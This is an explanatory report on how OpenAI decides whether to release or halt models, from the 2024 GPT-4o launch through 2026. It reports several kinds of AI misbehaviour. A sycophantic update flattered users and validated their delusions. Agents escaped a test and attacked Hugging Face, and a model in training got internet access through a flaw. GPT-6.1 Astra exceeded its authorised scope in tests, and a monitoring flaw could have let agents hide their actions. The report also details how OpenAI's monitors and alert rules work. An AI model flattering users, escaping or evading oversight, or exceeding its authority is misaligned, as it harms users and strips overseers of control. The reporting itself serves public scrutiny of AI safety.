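The testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests and that his team had prepared carefully. It had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that there would be little time to study the results. He said the team agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

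In April the representative had arranged a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests of the final version turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The plan gave the testers some authority. Leaders would have found a warning easier to accept because it would have meant giving up a somewhat better model instead of the whole launch. But while the testers could influence which version came out in May, they probably couldn't influence whether one came out at all. The plan also would only have worked if a week was long enough for the testers to find a serious problem and for the SAG to recognise it.

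OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but they objected that OpenAI had treated the tests as an afterthought.

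Nobody in the Post's article mentions a revenue or usage target. The pressure came from the launch date, which OpenAI's leaders had set, and they may well have had commercial reasons for it. Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date", which suggests that launch dates put pressure on this work before GPT-4o. Neither man explained why the leaders chose that week or how a delay would have hurt them.

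### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI regularly changes the model behind ChatGPT without giving it a new name. One such update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

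The problem began in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

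In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.95 on user ratings.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Switching from the first set of weights to the second makes training favour flattery instead of honesty, although neither answer has changed and nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

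In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the finished update on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

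Before each launch, expert testers talk to the new model in what OpenAI staff call "vibe checks". Some of them warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good figures because a few experienced people were uneasy about it. It released the update because of the positive response from users who had tried it, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

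The figures from the A/B test were hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and the testers' unease was soft information. A manager could use the figures to justify releasing the update, but would have had to defend a delay with the testers' intuition.

According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the version of ChatGPT that staff called "HH" won because users came back more often. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had made daily and weekly return rates the main measures of success. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it.

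The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. If the Times is right, managers received a specific warning and OpenAI later made it sound vaguer than it was, though the accounts may describe different groups of testers. In both accounts, the user trial outweighed the doubts of some staff. Of all these decisions, this is the one most clearly settled by a measure of user response. Neither account mentions a revenue target, although return visits are useful to a company that sells subscriptions.

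### Why return visits were a poor measure

A trial of this kind can miss serious harm to a small number of people. Suppose OpenAI gives the old version to 100,000 people and the new one to another 100,000. The next day 60,000 people return to the old version and 61,000 to the new one, so the new one wins. Suppose also that the new version draws one user in 10,000 into a delusion. That is ten people in the trial, far too few to affect the result. If the delusion keeps them talking to the chatbot, they even count as successes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would mean 50,000 people.

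OpenAI already had some evidence that heavy use was not always a good sign. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by the Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes research by the company's safety staff and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use it more, but it is a good reason not to treat extra use as proof that a product is helping.

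OpenAI published the findings in March 2025, a month before the update. The safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but the decision belonged to the product team, and the researchers were unsure how hard to press it. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress until months later, when reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

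### The withdrawal and the new approval rules

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to The Decoder, that version also had problems with sycophancy.

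OpenAI then changed its approval rules. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The new rules address the choice that OpenAI had got wrong, but OpenAI does not say in its account who may block a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want to know who has that power, and to see an example of a popular update that somebody had stopped.

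According to The Decoder, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, two months before Altman's "code red", and cited the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen. OpenAI still had a target for usage and wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Its newer model, GPT-5, had stronger safeguards, but users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, so the company made ChatGPT's tone warmer again and let people choose its personality.

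Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave towards users, left for Anthropic around the turn of the year. The Irish Times reported that two people familiar with her departure had told the Financial Times that her mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT was "impossible". Vallone did not comment. Her task was hard partly because the chatbot's warmth, which led some people to become attached to it, also led many others to keep using it.

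In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to win users' trust, and that this reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's account supports the narrower claim that it failed to notice what its training had rewarded.

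### Advertising

Altman was initially reluctant to put advertisements in ChatGPT, but OpenAI introduced them in early 2026, with stated limits on what advertisers may influence.

A researcher resigned over the new advertising strategy after two years at OpenAI. She wrote in a New York Times essay of "deep reservations" about the strategy and of "a potential for manipulating users", according to KFGO.

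OpenAI's limits on what advertisers can do address only part of that worry, because OpenAI still decides how warm the chatbot is and how much it encourages users to keep talking. With advertising, the company can earn money from an extra hour of free use that would otherwise use computing power and bring in nothing directly. OpenAI could therefore keep every promise it made about advertisers and still have a stronger incentive to keep people on ChatGPT longer.

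Revenue explains this decision better than it explains the GPT-4o launch or the flattery update, because the purpose of advertising is to earn money. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the income pays for free access for many people who could not otherwise afford ChatGPT. Mint reported that by December 2026 OpenAI was keeping the free version and pushing both subscriptions and advertising. For people who do not pay, advertising is the "second step" between use and revenue that Brockman's memo described.

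### The adult mode

Altman announced the adult mode himself, writing on X in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. He said OpenAI had restricted the chatbot out of concern for mental health, making it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He also defended the plan on principle, saying the company should treat adults like adults.

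Altman's staff did not know the post was coming, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI only hours earlier. The Journal also reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. He therefore had a commercial reason as well as a principle, and the reports do not show which mattered more to him.

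When the council discussed the plan with OpenAI in January 2026, all eight members objected. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming strong bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council could advise OpenAI but had no authority to stop the plan, and the company had already told members that it would go ahead despite their concerns.

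Some employees objected because they feared compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. Engineers also had trouble building the feature. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added it to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

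Age checks were another problem. OpenAI planned to predict users' ages with AI instead of checking their identity, and its system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have meant treating up to 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A stricter setting would have caught more teenagers but probably also shut out more adults, who were the intended customers.

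### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, was one of the plan's critics inside the company. She shaped the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour and how OpenAI enforced them. The company dismissed her in early January 2026, soon after she raised concerns about the adult mode, according to the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI said that Beiermeister had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax* reported that the company also said her departure was unrelated to any objection she had raised. Beiermeister told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* also included her denial.

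The timing is suspicious but not conclusive, because a company may have an unrelated reason to dismiss someone who has criticised its plans. Whatever the reason, a senior critic of the adult mode was gone before its launch. Other employees who believed that she had lost her job for objecting would also have become more careful about objecting, even if they were wrong about the reason. Fama and Jensen's advice to protect people who report on top managers applies to executives in her position too.

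### Why OpenAI shelved the adult mode

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment. It told the news agency AFP that it had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

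Investors may have had more influence than the wellbeing council. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this may have been the decisive objection. The timing gives that some support, since OpenAI pressed on after the council's unanimous warning in January and gave up in March. But by then the engineers still had not solved the problems with age checks and illegal content, which alone could have stopped a launch.

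The harm that the council feared was also becoming a business risk. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in the week it shelved the adult mode it listed them among the main risks in a financial document for investors. A company can weigh the possible cost of a lawsuit against a revenue forecast more easily than it can weigh a warning about emotional dependence. Commercial reasoning, which had helped to start the adult mode, therefore probably also helped to end it.

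### Launch dates and announcements as commitments

Marketing has indirect power, because an announcement makes it harder to say no later. No one described a marketing department overruling the safety staff in any of these cases.

Suppose a serious failure would cost a company $100 million, and delaying a release by a month would prevent any failure during that month but cost $2 million in lost sales. The company should wait if it thinks the chance of a failure that month is above 2%. Now suppose it has announced a date, booked an event and told its partners, so that waiting costs $10 million. It should now wait only if the chance is above 10%. An executive who puts the chance at 5% would have waited before the announcement but goes ahead after it, although the product is no safer. Whoever made the announcement has therefore influenced the release decision, perhaps without meaning to or seeing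 a test result.

In his post about the adult mode, Altman set a date and wrote that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out of explicit conversations. Staff then had to make that claim true. Anyone who reported that the age checks were failing was contradicting the chief executive's public statement, which is harder than correcting a draft.

The flattery update was much easier to withdraw, partly because OpenAI had not announced it. The company had expected the change to be too subtle to need publicity, so it had no event to cancel or promise to take back. It has since said that it will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. This is better for users, who ought to know when a product they rely on has changed, but it also makes withdrawing an update a little more embarrassing.

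Dropping a product can also mean losing deals with partners. When OpenAI announced the end of Sora, in the same week that it shelved the adult mode, it lost a three-year agreement to use Disney characters and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. No money had changed hands, which probably made the decision easier than it would have been a few months later.

OpenAI sometimes abandons public launch dates. It dropped the date for the adult mode, and in September 2026 it dropped the date for its next-generation model. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October.

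## Who can stop a model release at OpenAI

Altman, or anyone he designates, decides whether OpenAI releases a model. Safety staff advise him, and the directors above him can overrule him. OpenAI halted parts of its training several times in the second half of 2026 and shelved one planned release. In its public accounts of these decisions, OpenAI uses "we" and does not name who made them.

It is fairly easy to establish who has the formal power to stop a release from OpenAI's published rules and the terms it agreed with two state attorneys general. Evidence of who has used that power comes from company posts, reporters' unnamed sources, and a few people who spoke openly or under oath.

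### From test results to a decision

The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 still appears to be in force, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. The framework covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users was therefore outside its scope. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under the framework: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

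The procedure begins with automated tests of the model. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented way to cause such harm. If the tests leave doubt, the SAG can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

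For a model rated High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and it can do so without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may lose the seat within a year. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material.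 This gives them a modest check on leadership, because they could see whether it had overruled the SAG.

The SSC can review any of these decisions and demand reports from leadership, but under the framework only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

In an example with invented numbers, a model is too dangerous to release. Tests reveal such a danger in 80% of cases, the SAG then objects in 90%, and leaders accept the objection in 70%. When they reject it, the board reverses them half the time. The chance of stopping the release is

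0.8 × 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 61%.

A board that always sided with the SAG would raise this figure to 72%. Tests that revealed 95% of dangers would raise it to 73%, even if the board didn't always side with the SAG. Directors could also act without an objection from the SAG, but they would have to learn about the danger some other way.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and provide information showing that they are stronger.

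Fortune (2025) interpreted the clause as allowing OpenAI to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk". The clause is narrower than Fortune's summary suggests because OpenAI would still need safeguards, but the level of safeguards required would depend on what its rivals do.

The reasoning behind this clause is sound in the narrow case where attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, because strict safeguards at OpenAI then protect few people. It becomes a problem when several companies reason this way. Suppose OpenAI scores its safeguards at 8 out of 10 and a careless rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the rival, and so could every other company with the same clause. The most useful condition is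 that OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, because outsiders would then know that it had lowered its safeguards.

### The terms of October 2025

The SSC gained a stronger power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the restructuring. They agreed not to, on the condition that OpenAI accept certain terms, several of which concerned safety.

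The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stayed with the Foundation and may require protective measures, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board. He is not a director of OpenAI Group but may attend its board meetings as an observer.

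These terms fill two gaps in the *Preparedness Framework*. The committee can halt a release itself, without having to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Directors of OpenAI Group also have a legal reason to leave profit out of a safety decision, unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, who have to balance safety against profit.

The committee is also more independent than it was at first. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, its original members in 2024 included Altman, the chief scientist and the head of security. Altman left that September, and Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter became chair. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, wrote at the time that the reformed committee could delay launches and that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases.

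Those briefings are a weak point because the committee gets much of its information from the people it oversees. Most Foundation directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. As far as is publicly known, the committee has never stopped a release, so its power would not yet pass the test Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

### The joint safety board with Microsoft

An earlier body, the Deployment Safety Board, had to approve releases in advance. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set it up jointly to review new uses of OpenAI's most capable models. Disputes about three of the board's approvals later became public.

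In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, according to *The Optimist* (2025), a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

Also in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's prior review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied using an OpenAI model in the tests, then acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4.

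The 2023 dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey writes that Altman told Murati the legal department had exempted the model from the joint board's review. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who told her he had said no such thing. She later gave a similar account under oath in a recorded deposition, played at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and testified that what Altman had told her was untrue. Her testimony makes this the best supported of the three disputes.

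The joint board had a clear formal power in each case, but someone else could decide whether a model came before it, or tell the directors what it had approved. Toner and Murati found the discrepancies only because they asked for proof. The *Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this weakness by letting the SAG make the final decision on whether the rules cover a model in ambiguous cases.

### The dismissal that did not hold

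In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote.

Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board.

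The directors could legally dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. They had also relied on little evidence. Sutskever testified in 2025 that most of the screenshots in his memo to other directors had come from Murati, and that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Fama and Jensen advised boards to hear from subordinates, but this was hard when the subordinates feared the chief executive. The directors had explained too little publicly to win over the rest of the staff.

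WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The crisis is therefore not an example of a board trying to stop a dangerous model, but it still matters to any director who considers stopping one, because staff who would lose money from a long delay could again threaten to leave. They would have less reason to do so over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive, and some would probably support the delay.

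### New lines of responsibility in 2026

The Information reported that Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March 2026 to focus on raising capital and building data centres. The safety team moved under Chen, the chief research officer. Altman may still make the final decision on releases, because the *Preparedness Framework* assigns it to the chief executive unless he designates someone else.

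The move brought safety staff closer to the researchers whose work they assess, so safety staff could learn about problems earlier. But their chief now also wanted training runs to continue. By August, Mia Glaese was vice-president of research and safety.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

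The two sides disagree mainly about the word "disbanded". Both say that senior staff divide the work by subject. Specialists may well do better work this way, but some dangers involve more than one specialty. OpenAI's example in the framework is a model that has strong hacking skills and can also act alone for long periods. Such a model could escape monitoring and prevent the company from tracking the other risks. Jain or the SAG now has to put the cybersecurity and autonomy findings together.

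### What the Hugging Face attack revealed about approval

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July after breaking out during an internal test. Nobody had yet had to decide whether to release the models, so a committee that met shortly before launch would have met too late to stop the attack. The *Preparedness Framework* covers important agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, and the company can apply it to a model still in development. But it generally requires safeguards during development only for Critical models.

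OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework only partly closes the gap. OpenAI applies its risk assessments to released models and, only in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. In the months before a release, the people who run the training and tests are best placed to stop something, and their authority became much clearer in August.

### The training pauses

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked individual workloads before letting them resume. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

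A wider stop followed in September, after a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's internet address system on the 20th to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account.

| What OpenAI stopped | Evidence | Did a published rule require it? |
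|---|---|---|
| Some tool use by frontier models in research clusters | The Hugging Face attack | No; the framework required only a review of safeguards that had failed |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | The attack, and early signs that a new model, Astra, might be Critical | Partly, if Astra was Critical |
| Its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The same, and too little evidence that the model would behave | Partly, if Astra was Critical |
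| Training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | The escape of 20 September | Only for the affected activity, under the alert rule adopted in August |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | Unclear |

OpenAI has not said whether Altman, Chen, Glaese or somebody else ordered these stops. Glaese explained the August restrictions to reporters. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met the new requirements. Her remark suggests that the safety side could at least enforce the restrictions, and that researchers had to satisfy it before they could use their chips again.

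The alert rule is the most specific power to stop an activity that OpenAI has described. Automated monitors look for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of such a sign. If the alert suggests a serious breach, safety, security and research staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

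This rule reverses the usual burden of proof. In the GPT-4o launch, testers who were unsure would have had to persuade executives to abandon a launch date, whereas under this rule being unsure is a reason to stop. Junior staff also don't have to prove a danger to someone who outranks them. The rule originally covered training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools.

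OpenAI has also built a "Control Room", which can stop a research workload from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay therefore comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. With an alert after 30 minutes and a check that takes another 30, agents could act for about an hour before the order came. That would be a great improvement on the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days, but hundreds of fast agents can still do damage in an hour.

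The rule works only if the monitors detect a problem. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, examined OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Their review covered the system as it existed on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it.

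### Astra and the rule on Critical models

OpenAI's framework explicitly requires the company to halt development in one case. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must stop until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard in 2025, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

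The instruction was tested in 2026, when OpenAI determined on 7 August that its model Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September.

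OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra in August. Some training and evaluations continued because they met stricter new requirements for isolation and monitoring, while many others stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. On a lenient reading, the new requirements were the missing standard and work that met them could continue, but a strict reading would have required OpenAI to halt everything until it had completed and adopted that standard.

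The lenient reading is reasonable, since a halt is meant to put protections in place, and OpenAI accepted significant costs and delays to do that. But it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after concluding that Astra might be Critical, and its September announcement still referred readers to the 2025 version. OpenAI therefore settled what "safe enough" meant while it had a valuable model waiting, when it should have done so beforehand. An outside body with the power to decide whether OpenAI had met the standard would have been useful, and the SSC was the obvious candidate. *Path to Astra* may satisfy the wording of the rule, but only people inside the company could judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

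### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. For example, a model asked to repair one program might also change another program's settings without permission.

OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company delays when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". The document does not say whether the SAG advised against release, whether Altman agreed, or whether the SSC stepped in.

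No published threshold clearly required the decision. The framework forbids releasing a High or Critical model whose safeguards do not sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A tendency to exceed instructions could undermine those safeguards, so the evidence could have triggered this rule. Leaders may also simply have judged that the model was not ready.

Of the 2026 stops, this one comes closest to a refusal to release a finished product on safety grounds. The company gave up a planned release date, though it may also have had commercial reasons to do so. It had spent two months explaining the Hugging Face attack and had just halted training after another escape, so a customer whose systems GPT-6.1 Astra damaged could easily have made a case against it. The decision would be stronger evidence of the company's priorities if the model had endangered only strangers and posed no risk to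 the company's reputation.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked on the evidence behind release decisions. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mikita Balesni had been seeking an agreement among AI companies to preserve readable chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that models write out, which people can check for signs of trouble.

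OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, the company referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

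The investigation followed an article in The Information on 1 September, which claimed that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who was helping METR with its investigation. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed the researchers. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to reporters.

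In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak or working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said he had followed the policies as they stood while the company was still making them up for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing his proposal and had discussed his work with directors and senior executives. Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove that access, and she had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

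Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI's main allegation cannot be checked without details it has withheld. The researchers have reason to present their conduct as normal, but OpenAI's own remarks support parts of their account, including Wang's permission to use the inbox. The researchers could have broken a secrecy rule in good faith if the rules for working with METR were unclear. OpenAI could also have enforced the rule more harshly because it distrusted their outside contacts.

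The dismissals could seriously affect other employees in either case. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside organisations or raise concerns. The researchers addressed their letter to the SSC and the SAG, among others, and asked for written rules on contact with outside organisations. Both bodies need staff to tell them when a test result looks worse than the summary suggests. The SSC can require reports from leadership, so it could ask for the investigation file and judge whether the dismissals were fair.

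### Reviews before internal use

In November OpenAI described a procedure that starts well before a release. A model first stays in isolated research systems without live internet access, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to outsiders. It needs a safety review before each move. During internal deployment, OpenAI monitors every use that involves tools.

The procedure is a good answer to Rosenbacke and colleagues' argument that a release is only the last of many decisions. A reviewer who keeps a model away from employees can prevent an accident that would otherwise happen before a launch committee reviewed the model. Refusing is also easier before the company has announced a date or signed up customers.

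OpenAI is less clear about who the reviewer is. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every release the rules cover. The word "may" could reflect the much larger number of reviews, since the SAG can't examine every training run. It could also give the people who want to move a model forward more freedom to decide without the SAG. A rule specifying which reviews must go to the SAG would make this clear.

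### The outside assessors and what they may publish

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff would work inside OpenAI as embedded assessors with access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

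Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of tests OpenAI uses after training. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

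None of the four can stop a release. Their influence depends on what they learn and whether they can tell anyone else. Under the publication terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.

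Information from employees is harder to use. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but may not repeat what the engineer said.

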